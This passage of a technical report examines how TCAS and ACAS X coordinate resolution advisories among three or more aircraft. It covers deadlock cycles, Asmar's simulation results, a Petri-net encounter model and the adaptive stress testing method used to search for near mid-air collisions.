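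Levelling off does not end the deadlock, because each system keeps sending the restrictions that hold the other two level. Lee and colleagues used automated search to find such an encounter in simulation. The ACAS X developers told them it was a known issue, which the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on at the time.

Address priority does not rule out the cycle, because it determines whose choice stands in each pair but does not make the three choices compatible. Suppose A has the lowest address and C the highest. A has priority over both of the others and chooses to pass above B and below C. B has priority over C and chooses to pass above it. Every pair has followed the rule, but A must now pass above B, B above C, and C above A.

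A is deadlocked too, even though its low address means it does not have to accept a restriction from either of the others. Its preferred RAs are a climb against B and a descent against C, and under Asmar's rules, opposite senses against two equipped threats lead to an MTLO. B is in a similar position because it has to pass below A and has chosen to pass above C. C levels off because it must respect two conflicting restrictions.

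A reversal could break the cycle. Changing any one or two of the three arrows produces a consistent order, but changing all three produces the opposite cycle. Each system reverses because its predicted separation from one particular threat is inadequate, without considering the other pairs, so all three pairs might reverse together in a symmetrical encounter. The limit of one such reversal per threat would then leave little opportunity to try again.

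### How likely a cycle is

A cycle can form only if some aircraft must cross in altitude, because if the higher aircraft in every pair passed above, the senses would follow the order of the altitudes. Either the highest and lowest aircraft cross while each keeps its position relative to the middle one, or the middle aircraft crosses both of the others and they do not cross each other.

TCAS makes this less likely because it favors maneuvers in which the aircraft do not cross in altitude. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle model this part of the TCAS logic mathematically in *Coordination Logic for Repulsive Resolution Maneuvers*. If keeping the higher aircraft above the lower one gives the required separation, TCAS keeps that order, even when crossing would give more. This offers less protection when the aircraft are almost level and there is little time left. Small errors in measured altitude or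 vertical rate can then change the sense a pair selects.

A cycle can also arise because the pairs may meet at different times. Suppose B and C are flying level, with B 100 feet above C, while A is 500 feet above B and descending at 1,200 feet per minute. After 20 seconds A meets B and is 100 feet above it. Fifteen seconds later A meets C and is 100 feet below it. Each projection is accurate, but together they put A above B, B above C and C above A. In this case A has time to stop descending and pass above both, which the TCAS preference favours. With less time, that option might not be available.

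A simple count illustrates how the problem grows with the number of aircraft. It is not a published result, and it assumes that each pair is equally likely to settle either way. With n aircraft there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) ways to draw the arrows. Each set of arrows without a cycle corresponds to one order from top to bottom, so n! of these sets have no cycle.

| Aircraft | Pairs | Ways to draw the arrows | Consistent orders | Share consistent | Share in which every aircraft receives both restrictions |
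|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% | 53% |

With three aircraft, the two inconsistent sets are the cycle described above and its mirror image. With four, there are 40 inconsistent sets. In 16 of them, three aircraft form a cycle while the fourth is free to climb or descend away. In the other 24, none of the four is free to do so.

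These percentages are not failure rates. Real aircraft fly at different altitudes, which makes the senses consistent far more often than coin tosses would. A cycle also leads to an NMAC only if the aircraft would come close enough while flying level.

With four or more aircraft, even a consistent order can leave a conflict unresolved. Suppose A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above D. B and C are both in the middle, so each receives "do not climb" from the aircraft above and "do not descend" from the aircraft below, and Asmar's rules level both off. This is safe if they are 300 feet apart, but if they are 50 feet apart, neither moves out of the other's way. Tests with three aircraft cannot reveal this problem, because a consistent order of three has only one aircraft in the middle.

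### Alternatives to pairwise coordination

The most thorough alternative would be to plan for all the aircraft together. The natural model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which several decision-makers share a goal but each sees only part of the situation. Asmar considered even approximate solutions computationally infeasible. A simpler model assumes that all the aircraft share the same information. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had tried this simpler model on two aircraft and found that forced cooperation performed better.

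Asmar tested a compromise that kept the messages but changed the table. Asmar ran the optimisation seven times, each time assuming that the intruder followed the previous version of ACAS X. The risk ratio fell by 6.5 percent between two equipped aircraft. Against unequipped aircraft, it rose by 8 percent if they reported altitude in 25-foot steps and by 25 percent if they reported it in 100-foot steps. A table that relies on cooperation is therefore less safe when the other aircraft does not cooperate, and in this test the gain between equipped aircraft was small.

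Another approach, implicit coordination, requires no messages about sense. In the method of Narkawicz and colleagues, each aircraft evaluates the encounter from both points of view. For the option in which A passes above B, it calculates the separation if A climbs and B continues unchanged, and the separation if B descends and A continues unchanged. The smaller of the two is the value of that option. It evaluates the option in which B passes above A in the same way. If the current vertical order gives enough separation by this measure, both aircraft keep it. If it doesn't, they choose the opposite order if that is adequate, and otherwise the better of the two. Because both perform the same calculation on the same data, they reach compatible answers.

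The proof covers two aircraft with accurate information about each other. Agreement within each pair does not prevent a cycle, so three aircraft would have to compare all six vertical orders and jointly choose the best. This takes little computation, but small differences in their data could make them choose different orders. Asmar's tests of a related method show that such differences can be serious even for two aircraft. With perfect vertical data and no sensor noise, implicit coordination had a risk ratio of 0.863 percent, which rose to 3.48 percent with realistic noise. Forced cooperation, which uses messages, had a risk ratio of 0.252 percent with the same noisy sensors.

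Addresses could also set a single vertical order for all the aircraft. If the aircraft with the lower address always passed above, no cycle could form. However, because this rule would ignore the aircraft's positions, half of all pairs would cross altitudes unnecessarily, and with three aircraft the address order would match the altitude order only one time in six.

It would make more sense to use addresses only to break a deadlock. The aircraft with the lowest address could choose the same sense against both of the others, which reverses only one of the three pairwise choices and always gives a consistent order. This would work through the existing messages, so a TCAS aircraft with a higher address would comply. The systems would first have to recognise the deadlock, and aircraft already transmit some of the information needed. In ICAO's format for ACAS X, the RA report lists every restriction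 the aircraft currently holds. If three aircraft each reported both restrictions, their reports would reveal a three-aircraft cycle. The coordination logic in Asmar's thesis does not use these reports, and neither Asmar nor Lee and colleagues tested this kind of tie-break.

A dedicated protocol for several aircraft could send an agreed order to all of them at once, but existing equipment could not process it. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS 7.1 on the basis that the two remain fully interoperable. EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards (MASPS)* (2020) define a newer type of coordination message for future systems that listen to other aircraft's broadcasts instead of interrogating them, but these messages have the same pairwise restrictions as those of TCAS. EUROCAE also warns that future systems will be unable to coordinate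 with older equipment through any mechanism that today's systems lack. In a mixed encounter, a group protocol would therefore have to fall back on pairs. The same standards assume traffic densities broadly comparable with today's, so they give little reason to expect that pairwise coordination will suffice in much denser traffic.

Extra messages would also use radio capacity. Kuchar and Drumm explain that TCAS units share their frequencies with air traffic control radars and reduce their transmitting power to limit interference. The aim is for no transponder to spend more than 2 percent of its available time communicating with nearby TCAS units. In dense airspace the total can exceed that limit, because every unit must keep enough range to provide protection. A group protocol would add radio load where several aircraft are most likely to converge.

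Turns could avoid the vertical ordering problem. Narkawicz and colleagues point out that coordinated turns are often in the same direction, as when two aircraft meet head-on and both turn right. Three aircraft converging from evenly spaced directions could also all turn right and circle past one another. TCAS cannot command turns because it does not measure the bearing of other aircraft accurately enough. The ACAS X report format reserves two bits for horizontal restrictions, but ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issues only vertical RAs.

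## What planned encounters with three to ten aircraft showed

Deadlocked coordination and late alerts can in principle bring aircraft too close together, and simulations of whole encounters are needed to show how often they do. Most of the available numbers come from Asmar's thesis. Asmar simulated millions of three-aircraft encounters, modelled on radar recordings, using a development version of ACAS X and, for comparison, TCAS. The thesis also includes artificial encounters in which up to ten aircraft head for the same point.

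### Where the three-aircraft encounters came from

Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith of MIT Lincoln Laboratory carried out the radar search that found 3,803 multi-threat encounters in nine months. Their report, *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (2009), also supplied the statistical model from which Asmar drew three-aircraft encounters. The model resembles the US model for pairs of aircraft but is based on far fewer recordings. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft*, by Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2009), used 427,367 encounters for its models of ordinary traffic, about 112 times the number of multi-threat encounters found in the radar search. Drawing millions of encounters from a model reduces the random error in a result, but it can't correct errors that come from building the model on too few recordings.

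Most randomly drawn encounters end with the aircraft far apart, so Asmar drew more encounters with small miss distances. This technique, importance sampling, requires a correction afterwards. If the sampler produces a certain kind of near miss ten times too often, each one counts as a tenth of an encounter.

Each simulated aircraft either carried a collision avoidance system or took no action to avoid the others. The equipped aircraft had realistic sensor noise and pilots who obeyed every resolution advisory (RA) after the standard delay. The unequipped aircraft in the three-aircraft tests reported their altitude in 25-foot steps, finer than the 100-foot steps that some real aircraft use.

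### The first test of cost fusion

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had already simulated 500,000 encounters between one equipped aircraft and two unequipped ones. They compared TCAS with the two rules for combining costs, min-max and min-sum:

| Probability per encounter | Min-max | Min-sum | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMAC, perfect sensors | 0.085% | 0.106% | 0.294% |
| NMAC, realistic sensor noise | 0.142% | 0.168% | 0.296% |
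| Alert, realistic noise | 72.8% | 64.9% | 76.4% |
| Strengthened RA, realistic noise | 9.0% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Reversed RA, realistic noise | 1.60% | 1.03% | 0.66% |

With realistic noise, min-max had 52 percent fewer NMACs than TCAS but reversed its RAs more than twice as often. Noise raised min-max's NMAC probability by two thirds and barely affected TCAS, so part of min-max's advantage depended on good sensors.

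The result was also sensitive to small changes in the costs. When the developers added a slight reward for staying silent, the NMAC probability with noisy sensors rose from 0.142 to 0.199 percent, and the share of encounters in which the system strengthened its RAs rose from 9 to 26 percent. A multi-threat result for ACAS X therefore applies to one particular set of costs, and the developers kept adjusting the costs for years.

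### ACAS X and TCAS with one, two or three equipped aircraft

Asmar's tests came two years later and used a more mature ACAS X, which ignored intruders that were not threats and could issue a multi-threat level-off (MTLO). The results below are for min-max and again show induced NMACs as a share of the NMACs that would occur without any system.

| Equipped aircraft | Encounters | System | Risk ratio | Induced NMACs only | Encounters with an alert |
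|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.39 million | ACAS X | 8.22% | 0.172% | 60.9% |
| Three | 1.39 million | TCAS | 8.92% | 0.368% | 82.8% |
| Two | 1.77 million | ACAS X | 10.1% | 1.50% | 58.8% |
| Two | 1.77 million | TCAS | 11.3% | 1.26% | 80.3% |
| One | 2.29 million | ACAS X | 9.34% | 1.43% | 43.3% |
| One | 2.29 million | TCAS | 12.0% | 1.71% | 65.5% |

ACAS X had a lower risk ratio than TCAS in all three settings. Its safety advantage was 22 percent with one equipped aircraft, 11 percent with two and 8 percent with three. It alerted about a quarter to a third less often. It also reversed its resolution advisories 66 to 82 percent less often, so its developers had removed the earlier version's main operational weakness.

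The comparison between ACAS X and TCAS is sound within each setting because both systems faced the same encounters. Comparisons between settings are less reliable because each setting has its own encounter set, and because Asmar counted only the NMACs involving the equipped aircraft when there was just one.

The choice between min-max and min-sum now made little difference. With one equipped aircraft, the risk ratio was 9.41 percent for min-sum and 9.34 percent for min-max, and the two alerted equally often. In the 2011 test, min-sum had produced 18 percent more NMACs than min-max with noisy sensors. Ignoring harmless intruders probably explains most of the change, since min-sum then counts the alert penalty twice in far fewer cases. Min-sum also strengthened its RAs about a quarter less often, so there is little reason to prefer min-max in these encounters.

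### When the third aircraft has no system

In Asmar's thesis, ACAS X outperformed TCAS on every metric in every scenario, with one exception. With two equipped aircraft and one unequipped, ACAS X had an induced ratio of 1.50 percent, compared with 1.26 percent for TCAS. Asmar acknowledges this exception in one part of the thesis but omits it in another.

In many of these induced NMACs, the system alerted because of the other equipped aircraft and sent its own aircraft towards the unequipped one. The RA was often an MTLO, which would have worked if the third aircraft had also been equipped and had moved away.

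Asmar's check against levelling off too close to an unequipped aircraft, with its example limit of 150 feet, can't prevent every such case. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the own aircraft levels off 400 feet above an unequipped aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. The check allows this because the gap is more than 150 feet. Ten seconds later the gap has shrunk to 150 feet and the system has to order a climb. The pilot takes three seconds to respond, by which time the gap is 75 feet. A climb at 1,500 feet per minute then only matches the other aircraft's rate, so the two remain within the NMAC limit of 100 feet unless the system strengthens the RA in time.

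Despite these failures, ACAS X prevented more NMACs than it added. Subtracting the induced ratio from the risk ratio gives the proportion of NMACs that the system failed to resolve, which fell from about 10.0 percent with TCAS to 8.6 percent with ACAS X. ACAS X left roughly six fewer NMACs unresolved for each additional one it induced. Asmar did not consider this conclusive, because people in the field regard an induced NMAC as worse than an unresolved one.

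### Mixing ACAS X and TCAS

Airlines will not replace TCAS all at once, so for years some encounters will involve both TCAS and its replacement. Asmar tested every combination of the two systems with three equipped aircraft. Which aircraft carries which system matters because the aircraft with the lower transponder address has priority in coordination.

| Lowest address | Middle address | Highest address | Risk ratio | Induced NMACs only |
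|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | ACAS X | ACAS X | 8.22% | 0.172% |
| TCAS | ACAS X | ACAS X | 8.44% | 0.325% |
| ACAS X | ACAS X | TCAS | 8.60% | 0.518% |
| ACAS X | TCAS | ACAS X | 8.74% | 0.650% |
| TCAS | ACAS X | TCAS | 8.69% | 0.439% |
| ACAS X | TCAS | TCAS | 8.73% | 0.495% |
| TCAS | TCAS | ACAS X | 8.84% | 0.596% |
| TCAS | TCAS | TCAS | 8.92% | 0.368% |

Every mixed group had a lower risk ratio than three TCAS aircraft, but five of the six had more induced NMACs. On average, the mixed groups' induced ratio was about three times that of three ACAS X aircraft. Each additional ACAS X aircraft leaves fewer encounters unresolved, but induced NMACs drop only when all three aircraft, or nearly all, have switched to ACAS X.

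The order of the addresses, which has nothing to do with the traffic situation, can double the induced ratio. With two ACAS X aircraft and one TCAS aircraft, the ratio is 0.325 percent if the TCAS aircraft has the lowest address and 0.650 percent if it has the middle one. Asmar does not explain why. Mixed pairs in two-aircraft encounters also did better when the TCAS aircraft had the lower address, with a risk ratio of 0.209 percent rather than 0.259 percent. But lower TCAS addresses don't always help with three aircraft, since the group in which two TCAS aircraft hold the two lowest addresses has one of the highest induced ratios in the table.

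In the tests with an unequipped third aircraft, replacing one of the two TCAS units with ACAS X lowered the risk ratio from 11.3 percent to 10.3 or 11.0 percent, depending on which equipped aircraft had the lower address. The aircraft that kept TCAS did not always benefit, since when it had the lower address, its own NMAC probability rose slightly, from 1.12 to 1.14 per thousand encounters.

### How much worse three aircraft are than two

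Asmar's two-aircraft tests, with both aircraft carrying ACAS X, gave a risk ratio of 0.185 percent. With three ACAS X aircraft it was 8.22 percent, or 44 times as high. For TCAS the ratio rose from 0.254 to 8.92 percent, or 35 times as high. The third aircraft may not account for all of the increase, because the encounters in the two tests came from different models. The three-aircraft set may contain more late manoeuvres or other difficult flying that would cause a system to fail even against a single intruder.

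Differences in set-up alone can change the results greatly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's figure for two TCAS aircraft, 1.59 percent, is about six times Asmar's, though neither involved a third aircraft.

The mix of remaining NMACs is another reason for caution. With two ACAS X aircraft, the systems induced more than half of them. With three, they induced only about 2 percent, and nearly all the rest were encounters that would have ended in an NMAC anyway. ACAS X left about 8.0 percent unresolved and TCAS 8.6 percent, although the two choose their RAs very differently. The similarity could mean that the set included some encounters that no vertical RA could resolve in time, or that both systems share a weakness, such as coordinating in pairs.

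There is some evidence that the third aircraft itself matters. In Lincoln Laboratory's two-aircraft study, equipping the second aircraft cut the TCAS risk ratio by 87 percent, from 12.29 to 1.59 percent. In Asmar's three-aircraft sets, going from one TCAS aircraft to three cut it by only 26 percent, from 12.0 to 8.92 percent. Coordination seems to help much less with three aircraft, though differences between Asmar's sets also affect this comparison.

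A cleaner experiment would remove one aircraft from each three-aircraft encounter and run the remaining pair through the same simulation. Any change in that pair's NMAC rate would be due to the removed aircraft. Asmar's thesis does not include this test.

### Following one advisory into the next conflict

A risk ratio measures how often failures occur, but it doesn't show the sequence of events behind them. In *Coloured Petri Net-based Traffic Collision Avoidance System encounter model*, Tang, Piera and Guasch instead started with the path of one aircraft and a chosen number of others nearby, and generated the traffic situations in which a TCAS advisory would lead to a new collision.

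A Petri net represents a process as a set of conditions and the events that change them. In a coloured Petri net, the markers that move between conditions also carry data, here the positions and vertical rates of the aircraft. A computer can follow every sequence of events the net allows, so it can trace each collision back through the advisories that led to it.

One example has three TCAS aircraft. The first is cruising at 14,500 feet, the second is descending towards it from 16,000 feet, and the third is climbing slowly from 14,800 feet. TCAS resolves the conflict between the first two by ordering the second to climb and the first to descend. Every advisory is sensible for the pair it concerns, but the second aircraft's climb brings it into conflict with the third, which it had not endangered before. The third cannot escape by descending, because that would put it in conflict with the first.

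The method finds possible collisions without estimating how likely they are. Tang and colleagues also left out the TCAS multi-threat logic and resolved the conflicts one pair at a time. The real system might avoid the collision by, for instance, ordering the third aircraft to level off. The simulated pilots always respond perfectly, so the model also omits variation in pilot response. The example therefore shows how resolving a conflict between two aircraft can create a new one with a third, but not whether the real TCAS would resolve it.

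### Why there is no comparable test with more aircraft

Only about 190 of the recorded multi-threat encounters involved four or more aircraft, far too few to fit a model that could generate realistic groups of five or ten. Newer encounter models have expanded the range of aircraft types more than the number of aircraft in each encounter. In 2025, Katz and colleagues listed models for small drones, air taxis, helicopter ambulances, gliders and balloons, but wrote that designers still use encounter models to generate pairs. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) also uses encounter sets with one own aircraft and one intruder, which the field generally accepts as the standard for measuring collision avoidance systems.

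For aircraft that fly without help from air traffic control, some of these models draw each path independently and then combine two of them. Adding a third path would be easy, but modellers would again lack data on how often three aircraft meet. For new kinds of aircraft there may be no recordings, in which case modellers have to rely on expert judgement even for pairs.

The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in its two main developmental tests. Such flights have to keep the aircraft safely apart throughout, so a deliberate convergence of ten aircraft is possible only in simulation.

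### Three to ten aircraft meeting at one point

Asmar built two sets of these convergences. One aircraft flies towards a central point and the others start around it, with some variation in their positions, so that all arrive after 40 seconds. Every aircraft carries the same system, either ACAS X with min-max fusion or TCAS.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Speed | 150 to 450 knots | 150 to 450 knots |
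| Initial vertical rate | 1,000 ft/min down to 1,000 ft/min up | 1,000 ft/min down to 1,000 ft/min up |
| Random vertical acceleration | None | Normal distribution (0, 3), in ft/s² |
| Random horizontal acceleration | None | Normal distribution (0, 6), in ft/s² |

In set 1 the aircraft fly straight unless an RA changes their path, so without a collision avoidance system they are certain to conflict. In set 2 each aircraft receives a new random acceleration every second and drifts from its planned path. If the 3 in the table is a standard deviation, the drift in altitude after 40 seconds is typically about 440 feet. Two aircraft aimed at the same altitude would then be within 100 feet vertically only about one time in eight. Set 2 is therefore less likely to produce a conflict among all the aircraft, but it is harder to predict which of them will conflict.

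The random accelerations also bring set 2 closer to the assumptions behind the ACAS X cost table and further from the straight lines that TCAS projects. Some of ACAS X's advantage in set 2 may come from this closer match to its design. ACAS X does not have this benefit in set 1, at least until the first RAs change the aircraft's paths.

ACAS X clearly outperformed TCAS in both sets, starting at either four or five aircraft in total. The exact number is unclear because Asmar gives the risk ratios only in a graph, and its labelling doesn't match the text. The text describes encounters with 3 to 10 aircraft, but the graph's axis is labelled 3 to 10 intruders, which would mean 4 to 11 aircraft. The thesis's conclusion also refers to intruders and puts the clear advantage at four or more, which would mean five or more aircraft.

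In one encounter from set 1, five ACAS X aircraft were all at least 248 feet apart in altitude when they met, so the lowest and highest were at least 992 feet apart. Ten aircraft passing through the same point with 100 feet of altitude between neighbours would need to spread over 900 feet. An aircraft climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute covers 500 feet in 20 seconds, so ten aircraft can just spread out enough if some climb and others descend early enough.

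Finding free airspace is easier than dividing it among several aircraft. With only three choices (up, down or level), at least four of ten aircraft must make the same one. Those aircraft can then avoid each other only through differences in the timing or strength of their manoeuvres, or in their starting altitudes. TCAS tends to send an aircraft over or under the whole group. This works for one aircraft, but if several try to pass over the same group, they will meet again above it. ACAS X more readily sends aircraft between intruders, which probably explains much of its advantage in the larger groups.

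Asmar calls these encounters unrealistic and uses them only to check that the logic behaves properly with any number of intruders. They are unrealistic because aircraft in real traffic almost never all converge on one point at the same altitude and the same moment, not because the traffic is too dense. According to an official US estimate that Tang and colleagues quote, the designers of TCAS planned for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. An aircraft at 450 knots covers that distance in 40 seconds, so even the largest convergence begins with fewer than half that many aircraft in the same area.

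The risk ratios from these sets therefore can't be used to estimate danger in any real airspace. They also don't distinguish between causes of failure, so a coordination deadlock, a late alert and a sound manoeuvre into a fourth aircraft's path would all count in the same total. The sets don't include unequipped aircraft or a mixture of ACAS X and TCAS, the conditions that increased induced NMACs in the three-aircraft tests. Katz and colleagues describe varying vertical rates, accelerations and miss distances as a common way to construct stressful encounters, but add that listing every challenging scenario by hand may be difficult.

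## How adaptive stress testing searches for a collision

Engineers can have a program search for difficult scenarios instead of listing them by hand. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) introduced one such search, adaptive stress testing (AST), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* and tried it on a prototype of ACAS X with two and three aircraft. AST uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a high score. The program chooses the random events in a simulated encounter, such as a pilot's turn, and scores well if they lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without being too improbable. Lee and colleagues, who belonged to the ACAS X validation team, described the method in full in a 2018 preprint and a 2020 journal article.

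### Why random sampling finds few failures

In Lincoln Laboratory's tests on the US encounter model, ACAS Xa had an NMAC in about one simulated encounter in 5,700. Nearly six million encounters gave about a thousand NMACs, which is enough to measure a risk ratio. But random sampling is a slow way to study how the system fails, because it doesn't use the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one. If two aircraft miss each other by 110 feet, the next simulated encounter is no more likely to bring them closer.

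There are also too many possible encounters to try them all. Suppose each pilot could only turn left, turn right or fly straight, and chose once a second for 50 seconds. Two pilots would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations of choices, and three about 4 × 10⁷¹.

A mathematical proof can cover every case in a model. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues) describes earlier studies that applied such methods to ACAS X. To keep the problem manageable, those studies analysed only the core of the system and generally used simplified models of the aircraft and pilots. AST tests the complete program in a more detailed simulator, but it can't prove that no failures exist.

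AST looks for the most likely failure, whereas many other automated searches look for the most severe one. Almost any encounter can end in an NMAC if the pilots fly badly enough. For example, an aircraft about to pass safely overhead could suddenly dive, leaving no time for any system to respond, but that failure would reveal little about ACAS X.

### How the score works

AST calls the random inputs that the search may choose disturbances. Let sₜ be the state of the simulation at second t, xₜ the disturbance at that second, and p(xₜ | sₜ) its likelihood. If n is the last step before the encounter ends, the search tries to

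maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), subject to the encounter ending in an NMAC.

The score turns this goal into something the program can learn from. It has three parts:

- If the encounter ends in an NMAC, the program receives a fixed bonus.
- If it ends without one, the program loses points equal to the miss distance, which is the distance between the aircraft at their closest.
- At every step before the end, the program receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances.

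Adding the logarithms of the likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among paths that end in an NMAC, the highest-scoring one is the most likely. Until the search finds an NMAC, the miss distance guides it, because a miss by 300 feet scores better than an equally likely miss by 900 feet.

The bonus has to be large enough to rank every NMAC above every near miss. The following example uses made-up numbers:

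| Path | Log-likelihood | Miss distance | Score with no bonus | Score with a bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely near miss | −20 | 120 feet | −140 | −140 |
| Unlikely NMAC | −170 | Not counted | −170 | −70 |
| Likelier NMAC | −60 | Not counted | −60 | 40 |

With a bonus of 100, the likelier NMAC ranks first and the near miss last, as intended. With no bonus, the near miss outranks the unlikely NMAC. If the search had found the unlikely NMAC but not the likelier one, it would then return the near miss, and the engineers would not learn about the failure.

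The bonus needed depends on the units used for miss distance. If the simulator measured it in nautical miles, 120 feet would subtract only 0.02 points and the near miss would score −20.02. With a bonus of 100, the unlikely NMAC would score −70, still below the near miss, so the bonus would have to be about 150.

Lee and colleagues do not give the value of their bonus, but it may have mattered little if they measured miss distance in feet. Aircraft that avoid an NMAC are always at least 100 feet apart, so even with no bonus, an encounter without an NMAC could score higher than one with an NMAC only if it were more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

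*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the ACAS X score differently, with an infinite penalty for paths that avoid an NMAC and no term for miss distance. Taken literally, this would give every path without an NMAC the same score, however close the aircraft came, so the search would have no guidance until it happened to find an NMAC.

All NMACs receive the same bonus, whether the aircraft hit each other or pass 90 feet apart. Once the search has found an NMAC, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one.

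Turn rates and vertical speeds vary continuously, so p is a probability density. It can rank paths from the same starting position, but it is not the probability that an encounter will happen, and it does not account for how rare the starting position is. Comparing encounters with different durations or numbers of aircraft is less meaningful because their scores are products of different numbers of densities.

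Koren and colleagues point out that the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This limit applies to each failure path separately, so many unlikely paths could still add up to a substantial risk. The limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that AST can settle on a path that is only better than similar ones.

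### Replaying a program with hidden state

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program. Lee and colleagues could start it and advance it one step at a time, but they could not read or set its internal state, such as its current estimates of the other aircraft's movements. This makes it hard to return to a promising moment and try something different. Returning to the 20-second point, for example, would require restoring ACAS X's internal state as well as the aircraft's positions.

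They got around this by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates these from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. At each step, AST gives the simulator a seed, which determines what every pilot tries to do in the next second. To return to the situation at 20 seconds, AST restarts the encounter and replays the first 20 seeds, so it can use the list of seeds in place of the hidden state.

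The simulator needs only three functions: reset the encounter, advance it by one step with a given seed, and check whether it has ended. After each step it returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether an NMAC has occurred, and the miss distance. AST's final result is a list of seeds, so developers can replay the failure exactly.

The drawback is that similar seeds do not produce similar manoeuvres. One seed might produce a gentle left turn and the next a steep climb, so the search can't make a turn slightly sharper by changing the seed slightly and can only try other seeds. If it picks them at random, each manoeuvre comes up as often as the encounter model predicts, so wild manoeuvres are rare from the beginning.

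The JuliaHub documentation for AdaStress, a later software package for AST, also describes a "gray-box" option, in which the simulator makes its environment available to the search. The search can then sample the random variables directly instead of using seeds.

### One iteration of the search

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to decide which seeds to try. The tree begins at the start of the encounter and each branch is a seed, so each point in the tree represents the list of seeds leading to it. At each point, the program records the number of visits, the seeds tried and the average score that followed each seed.

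Each iteration simulates one encounter from start to finish:

1. The program resets the simulator and begins at the root of the tree.
2. It decides whether to try a new seed. It does so if the number of seeds already tried at that point is below k × N^α, where N is the number of visits. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which gives a limit of about 25 seeds after 100 visits and 177 after 1,000.
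3. If it has reached the limit, it chooses the existing seed x with the highest value of Q(x) + c × √(ln N / N(x)). Here Q(x) is the average score after that seed, N(x) is the number of times the program has tried it, and c is 100.
4. It advances the simulator with the chosen seed and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree. It adds that point, then picks random seeds until the encounter ends.
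5. It adds up the score and updates the average for every seed it chose within the tree. The formula is Q(x) ← Q(x) + (q − Q(x)) / N(x), where q is the score earned from that seed onwards.

The limit in step 2 is called progressive widening. There are so many possible seeds that, without a limit, the program could keep trying new ones and never return to those that had worked well.

The formula in step 3 favors seeds that have scored well and seeds that have had few tries. Suppose the program has visited a point 1,000 times. One seed averages −900 over 50 tries, and another averages −960 over 5 tries. The second term adds 37 to the first seed and 118 to the second, for totals of −863 and −842. The program chooses the second seed because five tries are too few to rule it out. If the next try scores −600, the second seed's average rises to −900.

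The tree grows by only one point per iteration, so it rarely reaches far into an encounter. After 1,000 iterations the root has about 177 seeds, each visited fewer than six times on average. On most branches, the program has therefore made informed choices for only the first few seconds and chosen the rest at random. The best path found usually includes a random stretch, so Lee and colleagues had the program save the highest-scoring complete path separately. In theory the search approaches the best possible path as the number of iterations grows without limit, but their searches used 1,000 to 3,000 iterations, which doesn't guarantee a path close to the best.

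### What the search could change

In these tests the search controlled only how each pilot intended to turn, climb or descend, and change speed from second to second. The US encounter model supplied the likelihoods of these manoeuvres. When a pilot began to follow a resolution advisory (RA), the RA determined the aircraft's vertical movement, but the search still controlled its turns and speed.

The search also kept control during the five seconds before a pilot responded to a first RA, so it could make the pilot climb after an order to descend. Lee and colleagues found several NMACs of this kind, but ACAS X resolved most such cases, and an NMAC usually required very aggressive manoeuvres that real pilots rarely make. The ACAS X team already knew about the problem, so a later version of the search heavily penalised strong acceleration against an RA.

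Everything else followed fixed rules. All the aircraft carried the same system, and the pilots always complied after the standard delays. They accelerated at a quarter of gravity to reach a vertical rate of 1,500 feet per minute, which takes about three seconds from level flight, and at a third of gravity to reach 2,500 feet per minute. The sensors had no random noise, but ACAS X still had to estimate each intruder's vertical rate from a series of altitude reports.

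These assumptions probably make ACAS X look safer in some respects and more dangerous in others. Sensor noise caused additional NMACs in earlier three-aircraft tests, but this search had no noise, so it couldn't find such failures. It also couldn't find failures caused by an unequipped aircraft or a pilot who ignores an RA. On the other hand, the simulator left out the effect of the traffic alerts that come before RAs. Some simulated pilots turned or climbed suddenly towards another aircraft, which a real pilot who had received an alert would be less likely to do.

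### Three aircraft on a circle

Each search keeps the same starting position throughout. For two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew these positions from the US encounter model. For three, they used the Star model, which places the aircraft 120 degrees apart on a circle, all heading for the centre. It draws each aircraft's speed, altitude and vertical rate uniformly at random from set ranges. Without intervention, the aircraft's paths cross after about 40 seconds, so an aircraft flying at 300 knots would start about 3.3 nautical miles from the centre.

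Like Asmar's artificial convergences, the Star model does not represent how often such encounters happen. It also brings all three aircraft together at about the same time, so it is less suited to studying encounters in which a third aircraft joins late.

A third aircraft makes the search harder because a single seed determines what all the pilots do. Each seed sets a turn rate, a vertical rate and a change in speed for each pilot, which makes six values with two aircraft and nine with three. The search can't keep a useful turn by one aircraft while trying different manoeuvres for the other two, because a new seed changes all three.

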